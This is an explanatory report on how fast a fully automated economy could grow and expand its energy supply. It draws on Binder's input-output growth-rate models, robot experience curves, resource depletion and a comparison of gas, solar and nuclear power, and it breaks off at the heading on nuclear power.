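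Davidson and Hadshar guess that scarce resources will not hold back growth, though they call this an important subject for further research. They argue that past economies got around shortages through efficiency, substitutes and better mining. But none of those economies was growing by 30% a year.

They do treat energy as the eventual limit on the number of robots. If machines could use 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth, and each robot needed only the 100 watts of a human body, there could be 100 trillion robots. This estimate leaves out the energy needed to build and maintain them. If each robot instead used 2.3 kilowatts, as the average person does today, the limit would be about 4 trillion.

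### Why later doublings might be faster

Many products get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience, a pattern known as an experience curve. Davidson and Hadshar assume that when robots and their supporting machinery cost half as much, the same output can build twice as many, so their growth rate doubles. If costs halve after every n doublings of cumulative production, and the first doubling takes T years, then the doubling that follows k earlier ones takes

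T × 2^(−k/n)

The table shows the effect when the first doubling takes one year.

| Doublings needed to halve costs (n) | Years to grow about a thousandfold | Time taken by the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Costs never fall | 10 | 1 year |
| 10 | 7.5 | 6 months |
| 5 | 5.8 | 3 months |
| 3 | 4.4 | 6 weeks |
| 1 | 2.0 | Less than a day |

Davidson and Hadshar expect n, the number of doublings needed to halve the doubling time, to be between one and five for robots. The studies they cite put it at about three for the whole economy and between two and ten for energy industries, so energy might improve more slowly than robots. If both started out doubling in a year, and n were three for robots and ten for power plants, robots could multiply a thousandfold in 4.4 years while power plants took 7.5. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that one type of capital that improves more slowly with experience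 could hold back all the others.

Their fastest estimates also depend on starting from a very small number of robots. Growing from 100,000 robots to 100 trillion is a billionfold increase, which would cut the doubling time to a few hours if n were three. In the most aggressive version, the doubling time falls below one second, which shows how unreliable such extrapolations become. But energy use starts from a much larger base, and Davidson and Hadshar estimate that it could grow by three to four orders of magnitude. If it grew by 3.5 orders of magnitude and the first doubling took one year, its doubling time would fall to about 25 days with n at three, or five months with n at ten.

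Experience curves measure money, not energy payback time, so even these figures may be too optimistic for power plants.

### The biological comparison

Living things show that self-reproduction can be very fast. Some bacteria divide every 20 minutes, and fruit fly populations can double in days. Davidson and Hadshar give more weight to animals with brains, since a useful machine has to do more than copy itself. Their more cautious example is rats, whose populations can double in about six weeks. From these cases they infer that robot populations might eventually double in days or weeks.

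Bacteria and flies eat food made by other organisms, so they are poor models for an industry that must collect its own energy. Shulman himself noted that bacteria reach their fastest rates only when abundant energy is available. Cyanobacteria and duckweed are better comparisons because they live on sunlight. Cyanobacteria can double in as little as 12 hours and duckweed in a couple of days. But they take carbon from the air or water and absorb dissolved minerals, whereas a factory needs metals that have to be mined and smelted.

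Algae also don't have to supply electricity to anything else. Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 4* (2026) points out that they cannot generate electricity, hold a large structure together or move energy over long distances. An industrial power system needs cables, and it needs batteries or other storage if factories run at night. In Binder's minimal solar design, adding 1,000 kilometres of transmission makes the energy payback time about seven times as long.

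Larger and more complex organisms also tend to reproduce more slowly, which might suggest that a whole economy would take years to reproduce itself. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that much of this slowness comes from the difficulty of finding food. In six weeks, farm chickens with unlimited feed grow far larger than wild adults. Humans also spend years learning, while a trained AI can be copied at once. The chicken example supports his point about growth, but the chickens again depend on energy that someone else has collected.

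### What sets the fastest copying time?

A more direct estimate divides the energy needed to make machinery by the power it can use:

copying time = embodied energy per kilogram / power per kilogram

Suppose machinery takes 100 megajoules per kilogram to make, and an industrial system, including its power plants, supplies 5 watts per kilogram of its own mass for making more of itself. The system would need 20 million seconds, or about 230 days, to copy itself. At 10 watts per kilogram it would take four months, and at 1 watt just over three years. More intelligent control could reduce these times only by changing the machines or how they were used.

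The usual reply is that future machines could be much lighter or more powerful for their weight. Duckweed can double within days on sunlight, which shows that physics allows such fast growth, but not that the equipment an economy needs could grow as fast. Binder argues that thin, short-lived solar panels could generate the energy used to make them far sooner than current panels do. The objection is therefore strongest against forecasts of monthly doubling with present technology. It does not rule out explosive growth, which needs a continuous rate of 0.262 per year. If all the available energy goes into expansion, even a copying time of just over three years allows a rate of about 0.32.

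### Would anyone build it?

Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, objects that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is. The same applies to Davidson and Hadshar's estimates. A calculation of how quickly robots could copy themselves assumes that capable robots exist and that their owners want to reinvest most of what the robots produce.

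Binder argued that competition would make restraint hard to sustain. If one country banned automated industry, another could allow it and soon have a much larger industrial base. He also argued that a few hard-to-automate jobs would not prevent a long boom. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other tasks could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. That is about 11 years of growth at 30% a year.

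Shulman's interviewer observed that such growth could mean building thousands of nuclear plants every few months, when the world struggles to build a dozen a year. Shulman similarly replied that the number of robot builders would grow along with the number of plants. He also expected some governments to permit construction that others blocked, because the gains would be so large. In 2024 he considered a transition of this kind more likely than not to begin within 20 years.

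These replies give good reasons to expect someone to try, but the growth calculations are still not a forecast. The larger workforce would also help only if the supply of equipment and materials for power plants grew with it, which depends on how much each industry needs from the others.

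## How fast could automation expand energy with today's methods?

With today's production methods, a fully automated economy would take about four years to double its energy supply the first time, and could later double it at most about once a year. If solar power replaced fuels, the shortest possible doubling time would be about a year and a half. That is still faster than explosive growth requires, but the economy would have to reinvest at least 55% of its output to grow 30% a year.

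These estimates rest on work by Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, who set out the method in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder started from an input-output table, which shows what each industry buys from every other industry. The table covers power plants, mines and steelworks as well as factories.

### The Von Neumann growth rate

The Von Neumann growth rate is the fastest steady growth an economy's production methods allow when it reinvests all its output. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate it. An economy with only two industries shows the idea:

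- Producing one unit of energy a year takes 1.5 units of machinery.
- Producing one unit of machinery a year takes 0.5 units of machinery and 0.3 units of energy.

Assume that machines never wear out and nobody consumes anything. To make one unit of machinery a year, the economy needs 0.5 units of machinery in its machine factories. It also needs 0.3 units of energy a year, which takes another 0.45 units of machinery (0.3 × 1.5) in power plants. A stock of 0.95 units of machinery therefore produces one new unit a year, and the growth rate is

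g = 1/(0.3 × 1.5 + 0.5) ≈ 1.05 per year

The economy doubles in about eight months. If energy were free, the economy would need no power plants, so it would grow at 1/0.5 = 2 per year and double in four months. Energy slows growth because nearly half of all machinery must go into power plants. If power plants needed three times as much machinery, growth would fall to 0.54 per year, even if machine factories worked as well as before.

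An industry's payback time is how long it takes to produce as much of its own product as was used to build it, including what its suppliers used. In the example, a power plant that supplies one unit of energy a year contains 1.5 units of machinery, which took 0.45 units of energy to make, so the payback time is 0.45 years. Energy output cannot grow faster than 1/0.45, or about 2.2, per year. Machinery has a payback time of half a year, so it cannot grow faster than 2 per year. The whole economy grows at only 1.05 per year because the machine factories have to supply both industries.

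With hundreds of industries, the same calculation becomes a matrix equation:

(I − A − D)x = gBx

The vector x lists the output of every industry, and I is the identity matrix, so Ix is total output. A contains the materials and services that each industry uses up, D the replacements for worn-out equipment, and B the buildings and equipment that each industry needs per unit of yearly output. The left side is the output that remains after subtracting inputs and replacements, and the right side is what the economy needs to grow at rate g. The Von Neumann growth rate is the only g that balances the two sides with every industry producing something.

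The tables are in dollars, but the calculated growth rate does not depend on prices. Doubling the price of steel would double both the recorded value of steel output and the recorded cost of the steel in every factory, so the growth rate would stay the same.

### Results for the United States

*The AI Industrial Explosion* applies this equation to 2017 American data on 398 industries. Other government statistics show what equipment and buildings each industry owns and how fast they wear out. Binder also added roads, water systems and publicly owned power companies, which private industry depends on, bringing total capital to about $34 trillion.

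In this scenario, robots and AI replace all workers, but technology does not otherwise improve. A $30,000 robot does the work of about four full-time employees and draws one kilowatt. An AI server costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and replaces about 130 workers. The table shows the maximum annual growth rate, which depends heavily on how many hours factories run.

| Use of existing plants | Free labour | Robots and AI at central cost | Robots and AI at ten times that cost |
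|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2017 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Full capacity within existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Around the clock, with normal stoppages | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Every hour of the year | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 |

At the central cost estimate, the economy doubles in about 15 months if plants run as they did in 2017, and in under 11 months if they run around the clock. Binder later wrote that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly, but in the table it lowers growth by about 40%. Even so, every growth rate in the table is above 30% a year (0.262 as a continuous rate).

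Results are similar for other rich countries. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation with coarser data for 18 countries and discarded two with unreliable statistics. Rates for the other 16 range from 0.39 per year in Germany to 0.68 in France and average 0.54. He found no reliable data for China, where more labour-intensive methods might allow faster growth.

In an economy growing this fast, construction would rise from 5% of output today to about 20%, machinery from 1% to 17%, and basic metals from under 1% to about 7%. Robot factories and data centres together would make up only about 2%. Most of today's shops, restaurants and hospitals contribute nothing to this kind of growth, so the calculation leaves them out.

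Equipment data exist for only about 70 broad industry groups, so the calculation assigns each detailed industry its group's average. That average could hide a specialised product that is unusually hard to make more of. The calculation also treats the United States as a closed economy that could make its imports by the same methods as its existing industries.

### Construction lags

These growth rates assume that new equipment starts work at once. Construction takes time, so actual growth would be slower. The effective delay is only about half the construction time, because builders use materials gradually. If a factory takes a year to build, the average beam or machine sits idle for about six months before the factory opens.

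The next table shows maximum growth per year when plants run around the clock.

| Effective delay for buildings | No delay for equipment | Three-month delay for equipment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| 6 months | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| 1 year | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 2 years | 0.49 | 0.47 |

Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in 168 days. *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests that robot crews working day and night could build factories in three to six months. Even if the robots built no faster than people do now, the delay would be at most about a year, and growth would stay around twice the explosive threshold.

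Binder later gave each industry its own lag and got almost the same result. Those lags cover only the time it takes to make and install things. They exclude today's backlogs for turbines and transformers, because a backlog mostly reflects how many orders are waiting rather than how long a machine takes to make. Excluding backlogs is reasonable for an economy that has been growing fast for years, but they would still exist when the boom began.

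### Poorer ores

Rapid growth would also use up the best mineral deposits, most importantly those of copper. The ore miners worked in 1900 contained about 2% copper, while today's contains about 0.5%. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's stock of wiring and motors would require mining roughly as much copper as has been mined in all of history.

At 30% annual growth, the economy and its stock of copper would grow tenfold in less than nine years. Miners would then be working ore with about 0.15% copper, and each tonne of copper would take 3.3 times as much mining equipment as now. Below about 0.1%, most copper atoms sit inside ordinary rock instead of in separate grains of ore, and extracting them takes 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

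This has little effect on growth because mining is a small industry. If mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed 20 times as much equipment, maximum growth would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75 per year. Binder estimates that realistic increases for all metals would lower it by about 0.02. Iron and aluminium, which a growing economy needs most, are abundant. Aluminium can also replace copper in most electrical uses, since an aluminium cable that carries the same current is thicker but weighs half as much.

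Some rarer metals are harder to replace. Magnets need dysprosium to withstand heat, and in an economy ten times today's size, mining a tonne of it could take seven times as much equipment as it does now. Motors can work without dysprosium, but they perform worse.

Depletion would probably come sooner than these figures indicate, because they are based on metal use growing in line with the economy. An economy devoted to building machinery would spend 11 times today's share of its output on metals. Depleting oil and gas is the bigger risk. If the capital needed to extract them rose fivefold, maximum growth would fall from 0.79 to 0.58.

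Binder's central estimate combines these effects. It doubles the capital needed for mining and fuel extraction and adds a delay of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Maximum growth is then 0.59 per year (doubling every 14 months) with plants running around the clock, or 0.45 per year (doubling every 18 months) if they run as they did in 2017.

### Why energy limits the maximum rate

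Binder later calculated each industry's payback time. The calculation ignores construction lags, assumes plants run around the clock, and excludes offices and other things that only human workers need. It compares an economy that burns today's fuels with one that runs entirely on electricity from large solar farms.

| Industry | Payback time with today's fuels | Payback time with solar electricity |
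|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electric power | 30 days | 19 months |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| **Maximum growth of the whole economy** | **1.15 per year** | **0.48 per year** |

The two energy industries have the longest payback times even with today's fuels. If energy were free, the maximum growth rate would rise from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year, and machine tools and steel would become the tightest limits. The need to supply energy therefore reduces the potential growth rate by about a quarter in a fuel-burning economy and about two-thirds in a solar economy.

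Power stations have short payback times today partly because the mines, furnaces and lorries used to build them run mostly on fuel, which counts as the product of other industries. Once everything runs on electricity, the power industry has to supply all of that energy. Solar farms also need much more equipment than gas plants for each unit of electricity. Their payback time of 19 months limits solar power's growth to 0.64 per year, and competition for steel, machinery and construction slows the whole economy's growth to 0.48 per year.

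The figure of 0.48 is uncertain. *The AI Industrial Explosion* contains an earlier estimate for solar power, based on a slower economy that grows at 0.79 per year on fuels. On solar farms without storage, at 2023 costs, that economy grows at 0.61 per year. Four hours of battery storage lowers this to 0.37, or to 0.45 at the costs forecast for 2030. The two calculations are hard to reconcile because the later one, which gives 0.48, starts from a faster economy but finds slower growth on solar power.

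Binder accepts that four hours of storage would not power factories through the night. More batteries would lower the growth rate further. Factories could shut down after dark instead, but all these solar figures are based on round-the-clock operation. A rate of 0.48 is therefore a reasonable central figure for current solar technology, though it may be too high.

### Could a solar-powered economy grow by 30% a year?

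At a continuous rate of 0.48, a solar-powered economy would grow by 62% a year if it reinvested everything. If growth rises in proportion to the share of output reinvested, reaching 30% a year takes

0.262/0.48 ≈ 55%

of output, after replacing worn-out equipment. But 0.48 leaves out construction lags. With a fixed delay of L years between making new capital and using it, an economy that reinvests a share s grows at a rate g given by

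g × e^(gL) = 0.48s

At 30% annual growth, each year of delay therefore raises the share the economy has to reinvest by a factor of 1.3.

| Effective delay | Fastest annual growth, all output reinvested | Share reinvested for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 55% |
| 6 months | 48% | 62% |
| 1 year | 41% | 71% |
| 2 years | 32% | 92% |

If the effective delay were longer than 2.3 years, a solar-powered economy could not grow by 30% a year even if people consumed nothing. The effective delay is about half the construction time, so this limit corresponds to a construction time of between four and five years. Few solar farms take that long once building starts, so construction time alone does not rule out explosive growth.

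Reinvesting 62% of output is harder. Some East Asian countries have saved about 40%. The United States consumes about four-fifths of what it produces. If it suddenly reinvested 62%, consumption would fall by about half and would not recover until output had roughly doubled. After that, people could live better than they do now and still reinvest most of what the machines made. A solar-powered economy could therefore reach 30% growth more easily after its output had doubled once.

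The table applies to an economy that already runs on solar power, so it leaves out any early help from existing fuels.

### The first doublings

The Von Neumann growth rate describes an economy that has already shifted to heavy industry. Today's economy has many shops and offices but few machine-tool factories, and it would need several years to change. Binder modelled this transition with 71 broader industries. In the model, a planner decides how much of each industry's output to invest and where, seeking the fastest route to growth that keeps consumption at or above its present level.

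Machinery and basic metals double within months in this model, because they are so small today that redirecting a little of the rest of the economy towards them makes a large difference. An industry that starts from almost nothing can also catch up quickly. Suppose investors put a share f of GDP each year into a separate automated economy that grows at rate g and needs k dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly output. It will match today's whole economy after

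T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gk/f) years

If g is 0.6 and k is 2.5, the expansion takes 4.2 years when investing 13% of GDP, about the share the United States now spends on buildings, equipment and housing. When investing only 0.1% of GDP, it takes 12 years. The much smaller start adds only about eight years because the automated economy soon grows mainly from its own output.

Utilities, mainly electricity, are the slowest to expand of the industries that matter for growth. They are already large, so diverting a small part of the economy to them cannot double them, and each new power plant takes a lot of capital. Even if the economy reinvests everything beyond today's consumption, energy output does not double within two years.

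| Assumptions | First doubling of utilities | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Plants run as in 2017, no lag | 4.3 years | 1.9 years |
| Around the clock, no lag | 2.4 years | 1.4 years |
| Around the clock, six-month lag, up to 50% reinvested | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |
| Around the clock, one-year lag, up to 50% reinvested | 5.8 years | 2.6 years |
| Around the clock, six-month lag, up to 30% reinvested | 5.3 years | 3.2 years |

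Binder summarises the results as about four years for the first doubling of electricity generation and two for the second, or average growth of 19% a year and then 41%. Even 19% is well above the 12% a year at which China's electricity supply grew in the 2000s. It is also close to 20%, the growth rate at which scarce energy would reduce an otherwise explosive economy's output by less than a fifth over ten years, even with very limited substitution.

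During the second doubling, with a six-month lag, energy grows by 35% a year if the economy reinvests up to half of its output, but by only 24% if it reinvests up to 30%. Reinvesting more than about 70% hardly helps in the early years, because the machinery industries cannot expand any faster.

Some of the model's assumptions are optimistic. The planner knows from the first day which industries the economy will need, whereas real investors would have to find out and might not believe in the boom until it was well under way. The model also starts with robots that can already do every job. On the other hand, an economy on the verge of full automation would probably have more chip factories, robots and power plants than the United States had in 2017. Tearing down unneeded buildings for their materials would save only a few months, since most buildings are houses or are still in use.

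A more important limitation is that the model keeps today's mix of fuels, so the four-year estimate assumes that gas and coal plants double along with everything else. Binder did not model the transition for solar power, but it would presumably take longer, since solar lowers the economy's maximum growth rate by more than half.

### Would people reinvest enough?

Economists often estimate saving with a model in which people weigh consumption now against more consumption later. It gives the growth rate

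g = (r − ρ)/η

where r is the Von Neumann growth rate and ρ is the discount rate, the rate at which people value the future less than the present. The last term, η, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. A survey of more than 200 economists found an average of 1.35 for η.

The illustrative growth rates in *The AI Industrial Explosion* correspond to an η of 1.5 and a discount rate of 10% a year. Such a high discount rate would make sense if people feared that a war or another disaster might destroy their savings. With these values and all of Binder's other adjustments, growth is 0.32 per year (38% annually) if plants run around the clock, and 0.23 (26%) if they run as they did in 2017.

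The same formula converts the solar economy's 0.48 to a continuous growth rate of 0.25, or 29% a year. A six-month lag lowers this to about 22%. If η were 1 instead of 1.5, growth would be 34% even with the lag. Whether a solar-powered economy passes the threshold therefore depends on preferences that economists have measured only in economies growing by a few per cent a year.

Saving can have a very large effect on growth. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026) describes simulations by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania. With the same technology, growth reaches 11.7% a year when households choose how much to save, but only 2.2% when saving stays at 23% of income or output. These simulations use a different model of automation from Binder's, so they do not directly test it. But reinvesting 23% would not be enough in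 Binder's model either, because a solar-powered economy would grow by about 12% a year, even without any lag.

Binder expects saving to rise because the returns would be so high and anyone who saved less would fall behind. If two countries start with equal output and can each grow at up to 0.8 per year, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first produces more than twice as much as the second after two years. This is a good reason to expect heavy investment by rival governments and firms. It applies less to a world in which one group is far ahead, or in which voters demand a share of the gains straight away.

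### Who would buy the output?

Ben Moll, one of the economists who studied Germany's loss of Russian gas, doubts that growth will be nearly this fast soon. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that standard growth theory allows output to double every year. But they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and 4% to 5% a much more reasonable baseline. Explosive growth would require several conditions at once, including fast automation across the whole economy, no scarce physical inputs, and customers for everything firms produce.

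In the fastest-growing economy, most customers would be other firms. A steelworks sells to a machine builder, which sells to a solar-panel factory, whose panels power the steelworks. The calculation does not require households to buy any of this output. But firms invest because they expect to eventually sell to consumers or governments, and few would keep doubling their steelworks if those buyers had no use for more goods.

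Demand could probably absorb several doublings of physical output. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's output. At 30% growth a year, output would grow tenfold in about nine years. Governments could also buy weapons on almost any scale if they feared each other.

However, people can only buy goods if they have an income. According to EconoTimes, households that spend everything they earn end up as badly off in Fernández-Villaverde's benchmark calculation as if their consumption had fallen by 40% to 67%. The people with the most unmet needs might then have the least to spend. Machine owners could still invest to produce for themselves or for export, and governments could tax them and pay everyone an income. The demand objection is therefore a stronger argument about what people and governments will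 choose than about how fast industry could physically expand.

### Chips and regulation

Advanced chips could also hold back growth. Making them takes highly specialised equipment, and an industry-wide average could hide a shortage of it. Binder replies that chips are a small part of the capital a growing economy needs, so investors could afford to order far more factories in advance. He also thinks producers could expand output of less advanced chips more easily.

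That reply depends on how much computing an AI worker needs. Published estimates of the human brain's computing power span four orders of magnitude, and Binder uses a figure near the middle. At that figure, a 12-kilowatt server replaces 130 people, so each AI worker draws about 90 watts. If AI needed 100 times as much computing, each worker would draw about 9 kilowatts at today's chip efficiency, roughly four times the average person's total primary energy use. Data centres would then become one of the largest industries, and chips and electricity could both run short. Binder accepts that very high computing needs would slow growth, but expects the cost of AI to keep falling.

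The calculation includes only part of the effect of regulation. The 2017 prices include American firms' spending on compliance, but Binder's fastest scenario for construction lags removes all the time they spent waiting for permits. In steady growth, this wait need not matter much, because applicants can apply years ahead and tie up little capital before building starts. At the start of a boom, though, few investors would have applied in advance, and a three-year wait for permits could delay the first doubling by almost as long.

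### Would production methods stay the same?

The calculation assumes that robots would copy the methods of 2017, which firms chose because labour was expensive and capital was cheap. An automated economy would face the opposite situation, so Binder estimated how much faster it could grow with existing methods that suit it better:

- **No facilities for people.** Firms would need no offices, driver's cabs or payroll departments. Binder is most confident about this change.
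- **Better management.** In a typical industry, the most productive tenth of factories get at least 50% more from their inputs than the average factory. AI might close about a third of that gap.
- **Shorter-lived equipment.** A machine built to last 30 years is wasteful if the economy doubles every year, because it will be a tiny part of industry for most of its life.
- **Older methods.** American industry has replaced workers with machinery for decades, and its Von Neumann growth rate has more than halved since 1947. With cheap robot labour, an old steelworks design that needs more workers and less machinery could be the better choice.

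Combining these changes gives a maximum growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. The upper end is speculative. For example, the limits on how lightly firms could build each kind of equipment are estimates by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and aren't based on measurements. Only 97 of the 398 industries make products similar enough to compare across the decades.

The result also applies to an economy that burns fuels. Solar power is expensive mainly because of its equipment, so cheaper, shorter-lived equipment would help solar too. But older methods would help solar less, since nobody was building large solar farms in 1947.

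## Which energy sources could expand fastest?

Gas power could expand fastest in the first years of an automation boom, and solar power after that. Gas plants need the least equipment for the electricity they deliver, but explosive growth would use up the recoverable gas in about 8 to 15 years. Solar farms need several times as much equipment, but builders can finish one in about a year, and sunlight would last through many more doublings. Cheap robot labour would help nuclear reactors most, though they could match solar only if robots also built them in about three years instead of seven.

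### How the sources compare

The table compares energy sources on six criteria. The first two, energy payback time and construction time, limit how fast a source can grow. The third is unit size, because small units suit mass production and the first ones can start producing energy before the rest are built. Labour's share of the cost indicates how much robots could reduce it. The learning rate is the percentage by which cost falls each time cumulative output doubles. The amount of the resource remaining determines how long growth could last.

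Construction times and most plant sizes come from Lazard's *Levelized Cost of Energy+* (2026), an investment bank's annual comparison of American power costs. Most of the learning rates come from a study quoted in *Nuclear fusion for AI* (Araiinejad and Nair, 2026). For solar panels alone, an industry roadmap, ITRPV (2026), gives a rate of 26% between 1976 and 2025, and *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026) gives 26.7%. The fossil resource figures are Binder's estimates. Lazard does not separate labour from materials, so the labour column only roughly ranks the energy sources by how much of the work happens on site. A dash means none of these references gives a figure.

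| Source | Energy payback time | Construction time | Smallest unit or typical plant | Labour's part in cost | Learning rate | Resource left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | About 1 month, before fuel | 2 years | 725–1,425 MW plant | Medium | None visible since 2009 | 790 trillion cubic metres |
| Coal | About 1 month, before fuel | 5–5.5 years | 600 MW plant | Medium to high | – | Over 9,000 billion tonnes |
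| Oil | 41 days for oil and gas extraction | – | One well | Medium | – | 1,500 billion barrels |
| Nuclear fission | 7 months, before fuel | 7 years | 1,117 MW plant; small reactors up to 300 MW | High | 2% | About a century of uranium at today's use |
| Fusion | Unknown | Unknown | 50–500 MW planned | Probably high | 5% (forecast) | Practically unlimited |
| Onshore wind | 2–3 years, with grid | 1.5 years | One turbine | Low to medium | 12% | Limited by windy sites |
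| Geothermal | – | 3 years | 250 MW plant | Medium | – | Limited by hot rock within reach |
| Solar with storage | About 1 year for panels | 1 year | One panel, up to 730 W | Low to medium | 23–27% for panels, 20% for batteries | Over 5,000 times world energy use |
| Solar in space | Unknown | – | One satellite | Low | Depends on launch costs | Far more than on Earth |

The payback times are not strictly comparable. The one-month payback time for gas and coal is Binder's figure for the whole American power industry. For nuclear, *Techno-Economic Boundary Analysis of Small Modular Reactor Cogeneration for Hyperscale Data Center* (2026) uses an embodied energy of 4.5 megawatt-hours per kilowatt, which excludes the fuel cycle. A reactor running 92% of the time generates that much in about seven months.

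Philipps and Warmuth's energy payback time of about a year for solar depends on the site and on an accounting convention. Studies usually count solar electricity as the larger amount of fuel energy that a power station would have used to produce it. *Photovoltaics beyond the panel* (Beck, 2026) estimates that a large solar farm in Central Europe takes 2.0 to 2.2 megawatt-hours per kilowatt of capacity to build and produces 1.1 to 1.2 a year. If only the electricity itself is counted, payback there takes nearly two years, or about one year at a site with twice as much sun. Beck's figures also imply a payback time of two to three years for a mix of 80% wind and 20% solar, including grids and replacement parts, if the fleet lasts 30 years.

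### What learning rates imply

With a learning rate of r, the cost after k doublings of cumulative output is

starting cost × (1 − r)^k

If solar panel prices fell 23% with each doubling, panels would cost 7% of their present price after ten doublings. The other technologies have slower rates of decline, so after ten doublings batteries would cost 11% of their present price, onshore wind 28%, fusion plants 60% and fission plants 82%.

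However, these savings depend on output, and the solar industry is now so large that doubling the world's installed capacity would take nearly five years at the 2025 pace. Prices can also rise. According to Lazard, American solar electricity costs 81% less than in 2009 but 85% more than in 2021. Lazard attributes the latest increase to tariffs, interest rates and more expensive equipment.

Fission's record in the United States is worse than the 2% average. Araiinejad and Nair note that large reactors there became more expensive as companies built more of them. The Vogtle plant in Georgia is a recent exception. Experts consulted by Lazard suggest that its second new reactor cost about 30% less than the first. But two reactors at one site are weak evidence of how costs would fall over hundreds.

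### What automation would change

Automation would mainly reduce labour costs, but robot crews could also shorten construction and might keep projects closer to budget. According to Power Magazine, Benjamin Sovacool and Hanee Ryu of Boston University examined 662 energy projects in 83 countries and found that nuclear projects cost 102.5% more than planned on average, geothermal projects 20.7% more and fossil-fuel plants 9.7% more, while solar projects cost 2.2% less. Projects larger than 1,561 megawatts had a significantly higher risk of rising costs, according to Day. If slow or faulty work on site causes much of the overruns, better construction could reduce them most for nuclear projects.

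But more robots would not make concrete harden faster, and engineers normally rate it by its strength after 28 days. Automation also would not change the chemistry of steelmaking or the amount of oil underground. Robots could extract oil from poorer deposits, but that would take more energy per barrel. Learning rates (the percentage fall in cost with each doubling of cumulative production) might not change either, although faster production would bring the savings sooner.

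A rough calculation shows how much cheap labour could matter. Dividing Lazard's capital cost per kilowatt by the share of the year that a plant runs gives the capital needed to deliver an average of one kilowatt. For solar, the next table adds the cost of batteries that hold 16 hours of supply, enough for a night but not for a long cloudy spell. The last column accounts for the cost of waiting at 30% growth by multiplying the capital cost by 1.3 for each year of average delay. The average delay is again assumed to be half the construction time.

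| Source | Capital per kilowatt delivered | With construction time, at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Gas, running 90% of the time | $1,600–2,300 | $2,100–3,000 |
| Coal | $4,100–11,400 | $7,900–23,400 |
| Geothermal | $5,700–8,300 | $8,500–12,300 |
| Solar with 16 hours of storage | $8,700–16,100 | $10,000–18,300 |
| Nuclear today | $13,100–19,700 | $33,000–49,000 |
| Nuclear at half the cost, built in 7 years | $6,500–9,900 | $16,000–25,000 |
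| Nuclear at half the cost, built in 3 years | $6,500–9,900 | $9,700–14,600 |

The half-price estimate for reactors assumes that labour makes up half of the capital cost and that robots do the work for free. Even at that price, a reactor that takes seven years to build ties up more capital than solar with storage, though one that takes three years is competitive. The comparison somewhat favours nuclear, because robots would make solar farms cheaper too. It also favours gas and coal, because it leaves out wells, mines and pipelines.

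### How much fossil fuel is left?

Binder estimated how large an economy the remaining fossil fuels could build. By the end of 2024, people had extracted 1,572 billion barrels of oil, and about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remained. Roughly a third of the oil used so far, or 500 billion barrels, went into making the buildings and machines that exist today. Doubling the economy would therefore take another 500 billion barrels, plus the oil that vehicles and factories burned in the meantime. People have used only 16% of the recoverable gas, compared with 51% of the recoverable oil.

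| Size of economy (today = 1) | Oil needed, billion barrels (1,500 left) | Gas needed, trillion cubic metres (790 left) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 700–1,000 | 75 |
| 5 | 2,500–3,500 | 300 |
| 10 | Far more than exists | 675 |

An economy five times today's size would need about twice as much oil as remains. Kerogen shale, a rock that yields oil when heated, might add 1,000 to 1,500 billion barrels at very high cost, which would barely cover the shortfall. Gas would last until the economy was roughly eight to ten times its present size. By then, producers would have extracted most of the recoverable gas and would need three to four times as much equipment per unit of gas.

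The oil estimate may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that new buildings and machines take as much oil to make as the existing ones did over more than a century. A simpler method assumes that fuel use rises in step with output. If oil use grew by 30% a year from today's 100 million barrels a day, the remaining oil would last about nine years. At the same growth rate, starting from roughly 4 trillion cubic metres a year, gas would last about 15 years. This method is too optimistic, since a booming economy would spend much more of its output on energy-intensive construction. Together, the two methods suggest that oil would run out after four to nine years of explosive growth and gas after eight to 15.

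Running out of oil would not necessarily stop growth. Electric motors can replace most engines, and factories can turn coal or gas into liquid fuel, though the conversion wastes energy.

Coal is much more plentiful. People have burned about 400 billion tonnes out of more than 10,000 billion that are recoverable, so climate damage would become a problem long before the coal ran out. If the energy system's emissions grew by 30% a year from the current 38 billion tonnes or so, they would total about 1,850 billion tonnes over ten years. Climate scientists estimate that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C, so this would add roughly 0.8°C. Burning all the proved coal reserves would add a similar amount, and there is about nine times as much recoverable coal as there is in those reserves.

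### Fossil fuels first, solar later

The case for starting with fossil fuels is that they would get an automated economy through its first doublings sooner. Gas plants need about a fifth as much capital as solar farms with storage. In Binder's model, an economy that burns fuel can grow more than twice as fast as one that runs on solar. The warming from a short fossil boom would also be limited. Two doublings at 30% growth would take a little over five years and add about 0.2°C.

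The economy also wouldn't have to keep relying on its old plants, since they would provide only a quarter of the energy supply after two more doublings.

However, gas is harder to expand quickly than these figures suggest. Turbine manufacturers already have long backlogs. Lazard reports quotes of $2,400 to $2,600 per kilowatt for plants due after 2028, above the top of its current range. Drillers and pipeline builders would also have to keep pace. Coal is less suitable for a quick start because a plant takes five years to build.

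### The case for nuclear power

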